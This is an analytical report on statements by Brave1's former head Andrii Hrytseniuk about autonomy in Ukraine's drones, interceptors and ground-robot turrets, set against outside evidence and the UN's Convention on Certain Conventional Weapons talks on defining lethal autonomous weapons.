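# Andrii Hrytseniuk's Remarks and Ukraine's Drone Practice in the Autonomous Weapons Debate

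## What Hrytseniuk has said about autonomous weapons

Andrii Hrytseniuk is a Ukrainian technology manager who headed Brave1, his government's defence technology cluster, from May 2025 to October 2026. Brave1 looks for private companies with ideas for new weapons, gives them grants, arranges tests with the armed forces and promotes the results to soldiers and investors. In interviews while he was there, Hrytseniuk described drones and ground robots that need less and less human control. Meanwhile, states at the United Nations have been debating whether to restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched them on.

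Hrytseniuk had worked in IT for more than 20 years, mostly in banking, and had been at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation since 2023, according to dev.ua's *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump*, an interview from January 2026. He said in the interview that he had often regretted his lack of combat experience and military education, and that he made up for it by asking scientists and soldiers to lecture him for a few hours at a time. He no longer heads Brave1, which announced his departure on 19 October 2026 without naming a successor, according to Militarnyi's *Andrii Hrytseniuk Steps Down as Head of Brave1 Defense Cluster* (2026) and LB.ua's *Андрій Гриценюк йде з посади СЕО Brave1* (2026), both published that day. His remarks indicate what Brave1's leadership wanted until that autumn, but his successor may want something else.

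Hrytseniuk told dev.ua that eight state institutions founded Brave1, including the Ministry of Defence, the General Staff and the National Security and Defence Council. In a July 2026 interview with RBC-Ukraine, *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*, he said Brave1 was needed because, without a common platform, each part of the armed forces works with its own manufacturers and the industry stays fragmented. Brave1's grants range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias, and he called the total barely noticeable beside what Ukraine spends on finished weapons. Brave1 also runs an online catalogue, Brave1 Market, where units can order drones with points they earn in combat.

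Brave1's grants gave Hrytseniuk a way to influence the development of the autonomous technology he talked about. He described how Brave1 directs them in about August 2025, in *Ukraine Is Working To Develop Its Own Air Defense Systems*, an interview with the defence news site The War Zone. Where a promising kind of weapon barely exists or doesn't exist yet, Brave1 funds several competing projects and then lets the market pick among them. His example was the interceptor drone, which is built to destroy other drones in the air. A few brigades began experimenting with interceptors in late 2023 and early 2024. By the time of the interview, 62 companies had interceptors in testing or in use, and by May 2026 he put the number of producers above 150. At the time of the interview, Brave1 planned similar support for artificial intelligence, with a large grant programme for AI and missiles due to open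 the following week.

### From one pilot to a swarm

Hrytseniuk's fullest account of how drones will develop comes from a September 2025 interview with the Ukrainian station Radio NV. Low (2025) reproduced the English text from the news site New Voice of Ukraine in a blog post, *How AI and Drone Swarms Are Changing the Ukrainian Battlefield*. The wording is therefore second-hand and probably a translation, and the post is missing part of an answer just before the key passage. Its opening paragraph also mixes the interviewer's words with Hrytseniuk's. For instance, the claim that automatic guidance will help Ukraine shoot down more of Russia's long-range attack drones comes from the interviewer's question.

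In Hrytseniuk's account, one pilot at first flew one FPV ("first-person view") drone by hand, using the picture from its camera. Control was least reliable at the end of the flight. A drone closing on a tank may pass behind a hill or a tree, drop below the radio horizon, where the signal no longer reaches it, or fly into jamming. The picture then breaks up and the pilot loses control just before impact. To address this, engineers developed terminal guidance, software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen. Hrytseniuk compared it to a car on autopilot. Terminal guidance alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the target, but the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link is lost.

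The next step was group missions, in which one pilot controls several drones, because a single drone often cannot destroy a valuable target. He also mentioned software that marks possible targets on the pilot's screen. The last step was the swarm, which he described as many drones "operating autonomously even without a human link".

That is a stricter meaning than the usual one. A drone swarm is ordinarily any group of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each having its own pilot, and a person may still supervise the group. Hrytseniuk himself used the looser sense almost immediately. Asked whether one operator could now control several drones, he said yes and added that the first swarm technologies were already in use, "where different effectors communicate with one another", though not yet on a mass scale. (An effector is the device that carries out the strike, here a drone.)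 His claim about current use therefore covers drones that communicate with each other, but does not establish that swarms with no human link were fighting in September 2025.

Other people at Brave1 were more guarded. That same month, Max Makarchuk, its head of AI, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that Brave1 was working on a concept in which front-line drones would have no connection to a pilot "in the near future". The outlet added that the technology was not ready, and Makarchuk said the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. Hrytseniuk told Radio NV that Ukraine would not have its present success rates without AI, but gave no rates. Both statements can be true if AI is slowing a decline that has other causes. In Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*, which relays a Business Insider report, Brave1 representatives describe two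 lines of work on interceptors, one in which a single operator commands several drones and another in which drones coordinate attacks among themselves. The first was closer to deployment, which matches the order Hrytseniuk gave.

He also told Radio NV that, in his personal opinion, AI is "far more powerful than even nuclear weapons in some respects", and that Ukraine had not yet reached even 30 percent of what autonomy could do. In theory, he said, such technology could make large wars impossible if it could neutralise an adversary instantly, but he cautioned that many things would have to happen first. He did not explain how this would work. Moments earlier he had described a close contest in which Russia has strong engineering teams working on the same problems, and he did not say why the situation would be peaceful if each side hoped for an instant victory and feared that the other would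 achieve one.

The interviewer pressed Hrytseniuk on an objection heard from Europeans and Americans, asking how Ukraine can let AI make lethal decisions when that puts civilians at risk. The interviewer then suggested a reply, that Ukraine is fighting people who use civilians as human shields, but Hrytseniuk did not take it up. He answered that any technology must include safeguards, and that designers build in protections against striking the wrong targets and non-military places. He would not say what the protections are. He also did not say whether a person makes the final decision, which was the point of the objection. He first addressed that question publicly in any detail eight months later.

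### Fewer soldiers per drone

When dev.ua asked in January 2026 for Brave1's goals for the year, Hrytseniuk said the work that mattered most had to go on in "silent mode", unknown to the Russians for as long as possible. He was willing to name two goals. One was air defence good enough that Russia would lose money by sending more Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones it launches at Ukrainian cities. The other was autonomy. He described this as technology for hitting enemy targets in large numbers "without the ratio of one drone to one person". He wanted Ukraine to destroy more equipment and kill more Russian soldiers without putting more of its own people on the battlefield. (The English text of the interview has "mass destruction of enemy targets", which in context means many targets, not weapons of mass destruction. It is a rough translation, and it also turns the army's combat points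 into "eBalls".)

On Radio NV, Hrytseniuk presented autonomy as a remedy for broken radio links, but here he presents it as a remedy for a shortage of people. A country fighting a larger neighbour would need that remedy even without jamming. The goal of using fewer pilots does not determine how much control a person keeps. One pilot could launch ten drones and approve each strike, and the old ratio would be gone. But the pilot's attention would then limit how many drones could attack at once, so anyone who wants to attack with more drones per pilot has a reason to drop the approvals.

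Brave1 has also protected pilots by moving them away from their antennas. Hrytseniuk told RBC-Ukraine in July that many pilots used to sit right beside their ground stations and antennas, where an enemy drone could reach them while they were focused on flying. Brave1 therefore promoted remote control, which lets a pilot work from a bunker anywhere. Remote control had become standard for interceptors within a year, and was spreading to bombers and medium-range strike drones. It saves lives at the front without letting software make any decisions, though each pilot is still occupied with flying.

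Hrytseniuk's stated goal was the narrower one about numbers, but others have described the same programme in more sweeping terms. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* reports that the narrator of a promotional video at a Brave1 event in Lviv gave the goal as "a fully automated frontline", held by robots. Fedorov, the minister who initiated Brave1, told the outlet that he ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of front-line drones. Pilots could still choose every target if every drone had machine vision. That seems harder to reconcile with a front line without people, but a slogan in a video is weak evidence of policy.

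### A human on the loop

Hrytseniuk made his most specific remark on human control in May 2026, in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*. He gave the interview hours after the heaviest Shahed attack of the war. By his figures, Russia had sent more than 1,300 of the drones in 24 hours, nearly one a minute.

Asked how Ukraine uses AI, Hrytseniuk said that the country takes a very responsible attitude to the ethics. He said that a human is sometimes in the loop, "but mostly we use human-on-the-loop". In the standard terms of the autonomous weapons debate, a weapon with a human in the loop attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it can attack without approval while a person watches and can cancel. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with no person approving or supervising.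 Hrytseniuk said that the person on the loop can "arm, disarm, to cancel decisions", but that the system does not have to wait for a human decision. He gave speed as the reason, and said that Ukraine hits Shaheds much more effectively with a human on the loop.

It is safer to read "mostly" as referring to air defence against drones, where the target has no crew and there is little time to respond. The question was general enough that Hrytseniuk could have meant all of Ukraine's weapons, but the questions before it were about interceptors, and the only result he cited in his answer was the hitting of Shaheds. Nothing in the answer shows that Ukraine mostly attacks soldiers or vehicles in the same way.

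The word "arm" is also ambiguous, and Hrytseniuk's description fits two different arrangements. If a pilot flies an interceptor towards a particular Shahed, arms it, and lets software finish the chase, the pilot has arguably approved the attack. This is close to terminal guidance that a person can cancel. If a crew instead arms a group of interceptors at the start of a raid and the software assigns the targets, supervision is the only human control left, and the interceptors meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. In the same interview, Hrytseniuk said that Ukrainian pilots can now manage interceptors from any place in the world. This shows that people still have a part in flying them, but not when they hand over to the software.

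He offered no figures to back the claim about effectiveness. Citing the air defence command, he said Ukraine had hit 97 percent of the Shaheds in the attack, but he declined to say how many were hit by interceptors. The figure covers every kind of weapon, so it does not show whether interceptors do better with a human on the loop than in it. The claim is plausible for a target that a drone must catch at up to 200 miles an hour. Critics of these weapons have discussed how much supervision is worth at such speeds.

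Hrytseniuk did not claim that Ukraine now fights with humans out of the loop. But the future swarm he had described the previous September, with no human link, would fit that description if its software also chose the targets, because nobody could cancel an attack. This distinction matters a good deal to the states negotiating in Geneva and New York.

### Gun turrets on ground robots

The second half of the same conversation, published on 27 May as *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine's Ground Robot Arsenal* (Altman, 2026), turned to uncrewed ground vehicles. Hrytseniuk mostly described transport. The robots carry ammunition, food and building materials across the last 10 to 15 kilometres to the front, and made more than 10,000 such trips in April. Others bring back the wounded. He also counted more than ten models of combat robot, armed with machine guns or grenade launchers. These attack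 Russian soldiers and armoured vehicles, and also shoot at Shaheds, FPV drones and small aircraft. He said every combat turret in use has some AI, because the turrets do not work well enough without it.

Altman asked how the robots use AI to target drones. Hrytseniuk listed machine vision, object recognition, identification and classification, tracking, and "providing recommendations for the operator on what to do". Altman then asked whether the systems acquire the target, work out its distance, altitude and speed, and "open fire on their own". Hrytseniuk said "Yes", added that Ukraine was ahead of Russia in combat turrets, and declined to explain how they work.

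Taken literally, the second answer means that some Ukrainian turrets fire at drones without waiting for a person. That would agree with what he had said about interceptors within the same hour, and the phrase about opening fire came last in the question, right before his "Yes". But the question bundled several things together, and he had just described or implied most of them, such as finding the target and measuring its range and speed, so he may have been agreeing to the gist. He had also said a moment before that the system gives an operator recommendations, which normally means that the operator then decides. Altman notes that The War Zone edited some questions and answers for clarity, so the actual exchange may have been less clear than the printed one.

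Both answers could also be accurate if the turrets have one mode that advises and another that fires, or if different models work differently. The rest of the interview does not settle this, but a manufacturer's description of the firing controls would, as would an account from a crew that uses them. On any reading, his "Yes" applied only to shooting at drones. He had said a few minutes earlier that combat robots also attack soldiers, but he did not say that they do so on their own.

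### His words as evidence

These remarks seem to have had little direct effect on the international debate. A limited search under several spellings of his name (including Hrytsenyuk, Hyrtseniuk and Андрій Гриценюк) found no diplomat, campaigner or analyst who quotes him on autonomous weapons. Most of the people who repeat his remarks are journalists covering the arms industry. The Odessa Journal's *Ukraine accelerates air defense development with Brave1 programme*, for example, summarised his 2025 interview with The War Zone in its account of Ukraine's new private missile makers. He is more useful as a source on Ukrainian policy than as a participant in the UN debate.

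Hrytseniuk is a well-placed witness on Ukraine's funding priorities and the reasons for them. He helped decide which technologies got money, so when he said in January that autonomy was a priority for the year, he was speaking from something close to first-hand knowledge. Jamming, a shortage of soldiers and the speed of air defence each push towards less human control. An official who names these pressures is telling other governments what Ukraine would lose under a ban or a limit, whether or not he judges the size of the loss correctly.

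Hrytseniuk is a much weaker source on how the weapons behave, partly by design. He told The War Zone in 2025 that it was Brave1's "official position" not to share technical details about interceptors, because Russia would use them to build countermeasures. That rule is reasonable in a war, but it means outsiders have to take the safeguards he mentioned on Radio NV on trust. He also said in that interview that Brave1 generally speaks about a capability only after it is widely used. This would make his claims about current practice more reliable, but he was discussing swarms at the time and had just said they were not yet in mass use.

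Hrytseniuk's job was to promote the industry. He stood to gain by making Ukrainian weapons sound advanced to foreign buyers and investors, but he may also have gained by keeping their real abilities vague to the enemy, so it is hard to tell whether his statements are more likely to overstate or understate those abilities. Even the number of companies in Brave1 varies by source. Hrytseniuk told The War Zone in May 2026 that more than 2,300 companies were building weapons within the cluster. Three months later, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Built Its Defense Tech Ecosystem on Trust, And It's Paying Off*, an article by the technology adviser Valeriya Ionan based on a talk with Brave1's head of investor relations, put the figure at over 300. The two may be counting different things. But if a count of companies can differ by a factor of seven, a phrase such as "mostly we use human-on-the-loop" needs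 support from tests, crews or recovered weapons before anyone treats it as a measurement.

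## What Ukraine's weapons have been shown to do

The most detailed outside account of AI in Ukraine's weapons is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She found that software had taken over parts of an attack, mainly navigation and target recognition, while people still decided whether to strike. The weapons she examined did not usually find, select and attack a target on their own.

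Bondar found that Ukrainian law had no definition of an autonomous weapon, and that Ukrainian sources often call a weapon autonomous when they mean only that nobody is on board. In December 2024, for example, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry. It was Ukraine's first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines by remote control.

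### Why guided drones hit more often

Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. On front-line drones, this navigation is mostly terminal guidance, which Hrytseniuk described as a remedy for radio links that fail just before impact. Russian units make such failures more likely by placing small jammers around valuable equipment, and Ukraine's own jamming frequently disrupts Ukrainian drones too. If the pilot locks onto the target before the drone enters the jammed area, the software completes the approach even if the link is lost. Guidance also helps against moving vehicles, because the pilot's picture can arrive two or three seconds late.

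These figures are estimates, not test results. Bondar reports that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of the companies she interviewed sell guidance systems. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told her that cheap FPV drones usually succeeded in only 10 to 15 percent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 percent. For those pilots, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times their current one, less than the general improvement of three to four times that Bondar gives. A successful mission may also not destroy the target, because guided drones land within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius" and can hit a tank but miss its weakest point.

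Few drones had such software at the time. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

The long-range Lyutyi drone reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It could fly parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly steered the final approach. Analysts and intelligence officers had chosen the target long before, and one operator told CSIS that he received a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages.

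### A Ukrainian soldier classified as Russian

Bondar told the journalist Scott Nover, for the article *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that recognition software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Every branch of the military she had spoken to told her it did not trust the technology yet. She described leaving the decision to a human as a safety measure more than an ethical one.

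She gave no date, place or product, so the story does not show how often such errors happen, but it helps explain the armed forces' caution. By her account, engineers could already combine recognition and navigation software on one drone, which could then find and attack a target alone. No Ukrainian law or regulation prohibited this, but the armed forces did not allow it because the software made too many mistakes. If that was the main reason, decision-makers will see less reason to keep a person in the decision as the software improves.

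Bondar calls this practice "human in the loop", but she uses the phrase in two ways. She told Nover that a person gives the final confirmation, while her study also describes operators who can override autonomous functions. In the stricter terms of the weapons debate, an operator who can only override is "on the loop". Her finding is therefore more compatible with Hrytseniuk's later remark that Ukraine mostly keeps a human on the loop than the two phrases suggest.

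### Machine vision in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, similarly concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. The institute's analysts worked from published reports and footage and cited Bondar's study among their sources for this finding, so the two studies are not fully independent.

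In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer that had been testing machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". Its drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away. By then the Ukrainian and Russian armies had also turned to fibre-optic drones, which a pilot steers through a long cable. Jammers cannot block the cable's signal, so these drones avoid jamming without leaving any decision to software.

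Sixteen months later, Ukraine's Defence Ministry and Brave1 tested drones from seven companies on almost exactly those weaknesses. The Ukrainian news site Centre for Journalist Investigations relayed the ministry's account in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find and lock onto a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

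This is a clear advance on what the manufacturer had described, and the ministry called it the first large test of the technology with one scenario and fixed criteria. But three attempts per system is a very small sample. A system that hits only half the time would pass such a test half the time. If all seven systems were that poor, six or more would pass only about one time in sixteen, so the typical system was probably better. The results cannot show whether the typical system reached the 70 to 80 percent that Bondar's interviewees gave. The ministry also did not mention any jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles on the test range.

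The ministry did not say clearly whether a person chose the target. It said that a human makes the decision to use the weapon, and it described the technology as automatic guidance, which normally begins after a pilot has picked a target. But it also listed finding the vehicle among the drone's tasks. Most likely, the pilot confirmed the vehicle on a screen and the drone then guided itself to it. If the range held only one vehicle, choosing it was trivial, and the trials measured how well the drones hit a target rather than how well they picked one.

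The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but it gave no starting number. It said Ukrainian units were using more than 70 kinds of weapon with AI or machine vision. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, had reported in August that machine vision was widely used only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The institute's 2025 finding therefore seems out of date for guidance in that last stage, but it still holds for drones that choose what to attack.

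### An interceptor that waits for a command

Hrytseniuk had said that a human is mostly on the loop in defence against drones. In June 2026, about two weeks after that interview, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that an AI-driven interceptor had destroyed a Shahed in a combat trial in Kharkiv Oblast. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reported him as saying that the interceptor automated 95 percent of the process from launch to the destruction of the target. The manufacturer, a member of Brave1, had gone from a prototype to combat in less than a year.

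Fedorov said the operator watches the targets move in real time, selects one and gives the command to strike. The software then guides the interceptor, recognises the Shahed and locks onto it. It is unclear what the 95 percent measures, but the remaining 5 percent includes choosing the target and ordering the attack, so this interceptor has a human in the loop.

The product lends some support to the milder reading, in which a pilot has in effect approved the attack on each Shahed, but one product does not refute Hrytseniuk's remark. The evidence also comes from the minister who was promoting the programme, which weakens it.

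### Drones that choose their own targets

Fedorov had wanted more autonomy for years. In 2024, when he was digital minister, he said "We need maximum automation" in a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. In May 2025 he announced the first combat use of a Brave1 "mother drone", which can carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and release them against aircraft, air defences or infrastructure. The Kyiv Independent quoted him as saying that "AI independently identifies and selects targets". A few days later, the Institute for the Study of War judged that it was unclear how autonomous the system was, because it was still in trials.

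That July, Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine that fully autonomous drones might still be years away. The two statements are compatible if the mother drone has a narrow task. When people send a drone to a known airfield to look for parked bombers, they have already mostly chosen the target. Finding targets along a crowded front line is much harder for a drone.

George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War made a similar claim about the Hornet, an attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply convoys. He said in France 24's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet can select a Russian truck or armoured vehicle even with no connection to its pilot. France 24 analysed 13 strike videos that Ukrainian units had posted, and placed nine of the strikes more than 80 kilometres from the front. The videos are good evidence of how far the drones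 flew, but poor evidence of whether the drone or its pilot chose the target, because the explosion looks the same either way.

Soldiers' accounts can be just as ambiguous. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), members of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones, made by a company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can work with or without a pilot. They may have meant that the drones can do without a pilot only at the end of the flight. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own.

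In spring 2026, officials still described target selection mostly as a future capability. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office and a former intelligence chief, said in April that future systems should identify targets without continuous operator control. *A surprise for the enemy* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) quotes him as adding that "such developments already exist on our side", which could refer to finished weapons or to projects. A day later, Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press (2026) that the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". He thought a battlefield of networked smart weapons could be three to five years away. In May, Kramer (2026) wrote in *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile of Fedorov, that the use of AI in Ukrainian weapons was "still in its infancy". Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the AI was mostly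 identifying equipment, not soldiers. Max Makarchuk of Brave1 had been similarly cautious in September 2025.

On 30 July 2026, soon after President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him, Fedorov told Kramer in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026) that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone had no radio connection to a pilot and was not in mass production. No other senior Ukrainian figure quoted here has said so clearly that the country has used an autonomous weapon in combat, and Fedorov was in a position to know. But he no longer spoke for the government, and he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on at a private company. He did not say what the drones attacked. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from these strikes.

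Evidence about Russia's equivalent includes wreckage, which is firmer than statements. A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and LB.ua reported that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target. Meduza cautioned that the New York Times report on the attack did not show that drone's wreckage. However, Ukraine had already found similar wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. A drone without an antenna cannot receive commands by radio, and an outside investigator can check wreckage for one.

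### The reported attack near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian drone attack in which software chose to kill people. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. The attack he described had taken place two years earlier.

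By his account, Ukrainian forces sent ten small four-rotor drones towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. When the drones reached a set area, they entered what he called "Terminator mode" and searched for targets to attack. Nobody could watch through their cameras or call them off. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Operators later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the mission killed two Russian soldiers and calls it a one-off test.

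Smith points out in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that people still decided the drones could attack anything the software recognised inside a chosen area, but they did not choose any particular soldier as a target. If the account is accurate, these were autonomous weapons with the human out of the loop.

Kokhanovskyy is an interested witness, because he thinks Ukraine should change its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step. He said that his present company took no part in the test but that he had first-hand information about it, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, a Hungarian account of the interview. He also made the claim at an event run by his own country's embassy, with officials taking part, where inventing it would have been awkward.

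Nobody saw the strikes, so it is an inference that they killed anyone. The fighting around Chasiv Yar was heavy, and the drones that came afterwards could have found men and a truck that other weapons had hit. Images of the same ground from just before the attack, or any video the quadcopters stored, would help to settle this.

No official has confirmed the test. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, wrote in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Kyiv was unlikely to confirm it. He wrote that Kyiv's stated position is that it does not field systems that can select and attack targets without human involvement. Fedorov's remark about Crimea does not confirm Kokhanovskyy's story either, because Fedorov was talking about strikes in a different place and mentioned no deaths. Both accounts are compatible with Kyiv's position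 if "field" means regular use, which would exclude tests.

It is also unclear exactly what Ukraine forbids. Mako describes a ban on AI in the final stage of an interception, but that cannot be right as stated, because the Defence Ministry is openly buying AI guidance for that stage. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which would leave Ukraine free to use such weapons against drones. Bondar had found no regulation of military AI in early 2025, so the ban may be newer than the test, or it may be a military rule and not a law. Officials at the London event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban.

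If Kokhanovskyy is right, the attack came months before Bondar reported that people were making engagement decisions. A single secret test would not overturn her finding about normal practice, though it would show how much an interviewer can miss in wartime. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is more effective. Poor results would explain why Ukraine did not repeat the test, but so would a ban or concern about allies' reactions.

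### What the software decided, and what it attacked

| Case | What the software decided | What a person decided | Target | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyutyi long-range drone | Parts of the route | Target and most of the final approach | Oil refineries | Bondar's interviewees |
| FPV drones with terminal guidance | Final approach | Target | Mostly vehicles and positions | Bondar's interviewees |
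| September 2026 trials | Final approach, perhaps finding the target | Probably the target | Moving vehicle | Defence Ministry |
| Interceptor in Kharkiv Oblast | Route and final approach | Target and order to strike | Drone | Fedorov, as minister |
| Mother drone | Route, final approach and choice of target | Not stated | Aircraft, air defences, infrastructure | Fedorov, as minister |
| Hornet | Final approach, and choice of target if the link is lost | Not stated | Trucks and armoured vehicles | Barros |
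| Crimea tests | Choice of target | Not stated | Not stated | Fedorov, after his dismissal |
| Attack near Bakhmut, 2024 | Final approach and choice of target | Area to search | Soldiers and a truck | Kokhanovskyy |

The evidence is weaker for claims that give software a larger role. Many interviewees and a ministry test support the claim that software can steer a drone into a vehicle someone has chosen. The claim that software has chosen people to kill rests on one developer's account. In intermediate cases, software reportedly picks out vehicles. Fedorov's aides relied on the distinction between equipment and soldiers, but it offers limited reassurance in these cases because a truck, unlike a Shahed, has a driver on board.

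## What states have drafted and voted for at the United Nations

States discuss limits on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. At the Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, most parties wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but the parties together agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may not be binding.

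The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a result. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons, must also conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, under the mandate printed by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022). Some other weapons treaties lack the major military powers, but the CCW's parties include all of them, as the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament pointed out in a briefing. Any rule adopted there would therefore have the agreement of the states most likely to build these weapons, but those states can also block it.

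The group started work in 2017. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text, and delegations revised it for more than two years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, and a year later more than 70 did. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report, with Russia and the United States joining the consensus.

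### How the September report defines an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". Together they must be able to find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without an operator intervening. Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, called this wording a mixed success because it leaves important questions open (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

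In den Bosch answered some of them on the last day of the session. According to an automatic, unofficial transcript published by the United Nations, he said the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on the purpose of the design or the system's primary function. On this reading, a weapon that can attack without approval can still meet the definition even if somebody is watching it. Hrytseniuk's remark that Ukraine mostly keeps a human on the loop would therefore not settle whether its interceptors are autonomous weapons in the UN's sense.

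It is less clear whether the definition covers weapons aimed only at objects, such as other drones. The December 2025 version of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) stated that a system still met the definition if it could be used without loss of life, for example to destroy objects. The final report includes loss of life in the definition itself. In den Bosch said that delegations should read the phrase together with a sub-paragraph on the system's effects, and that any system with the described capability is included when someone uses it.

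The definition probably covers a weapon that can select and kill people, even while it attacks only machines. A gun turret whose software can pick out soldiers as well as drones would then qualify while it is shooting at drones. It is less clear whether an interceptor that can recognise only Shaheds would qualify. A Shahed has no crew, but the interceptor might mistake a small aircraft for one, or wreckage might fall on somebody. The definition does not specify whether such deaths count.

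The definition also depends on how precisely people choose the target in advance. In den Bosch explained that the report's phrase "specific group of targets" means a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack, the system still meets the definition. This implies that a weapon sent against a target its operators have picked out does not meet the definition.

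Terminal guidance would then fall outside the definition, because the pilot has chosen the tank. The reported attack near Bakhmut in 2024 would fall inside it, because people chose only an area and the drones were to attack whatever they recognised there. Interceptors used against a Shahed raid would arguably fall outside it if the crew launched them at one incoming formation, since the crew would have chosen a specific group. They would fall inside it if the crew told them to destroy any Shahed they found, because the crew would have chosen only a category of target.

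Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. In den Bosch said the new phrase has the same meaning. Sari doubts this because, in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the parts used can change from one attack to the next. A sensor might then count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could send data to one, and might need the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. This would matter to Ukraine if it builds the networked battlefield that its Defence Ministry's AI centre expects.

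### What the report would require

A week later, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, In den Bosch summarised the rest of the report. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements affirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with related prohibitions and regulations. They require "control and human judgment" so that attacks comply with the law. They also include measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects.

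These elements might not prohibit anything that is currently lawful. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" in the text reflects obligations that states already have. The paragraphs it listed include three of the four that contain the prohibitions. It also said that "control and human judgment" does not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that one paragraph leaves room for autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits a person has authorised beforehand. Other states do not have to accept this interpretation, but any government that wants to read the text narrowly can cite it.

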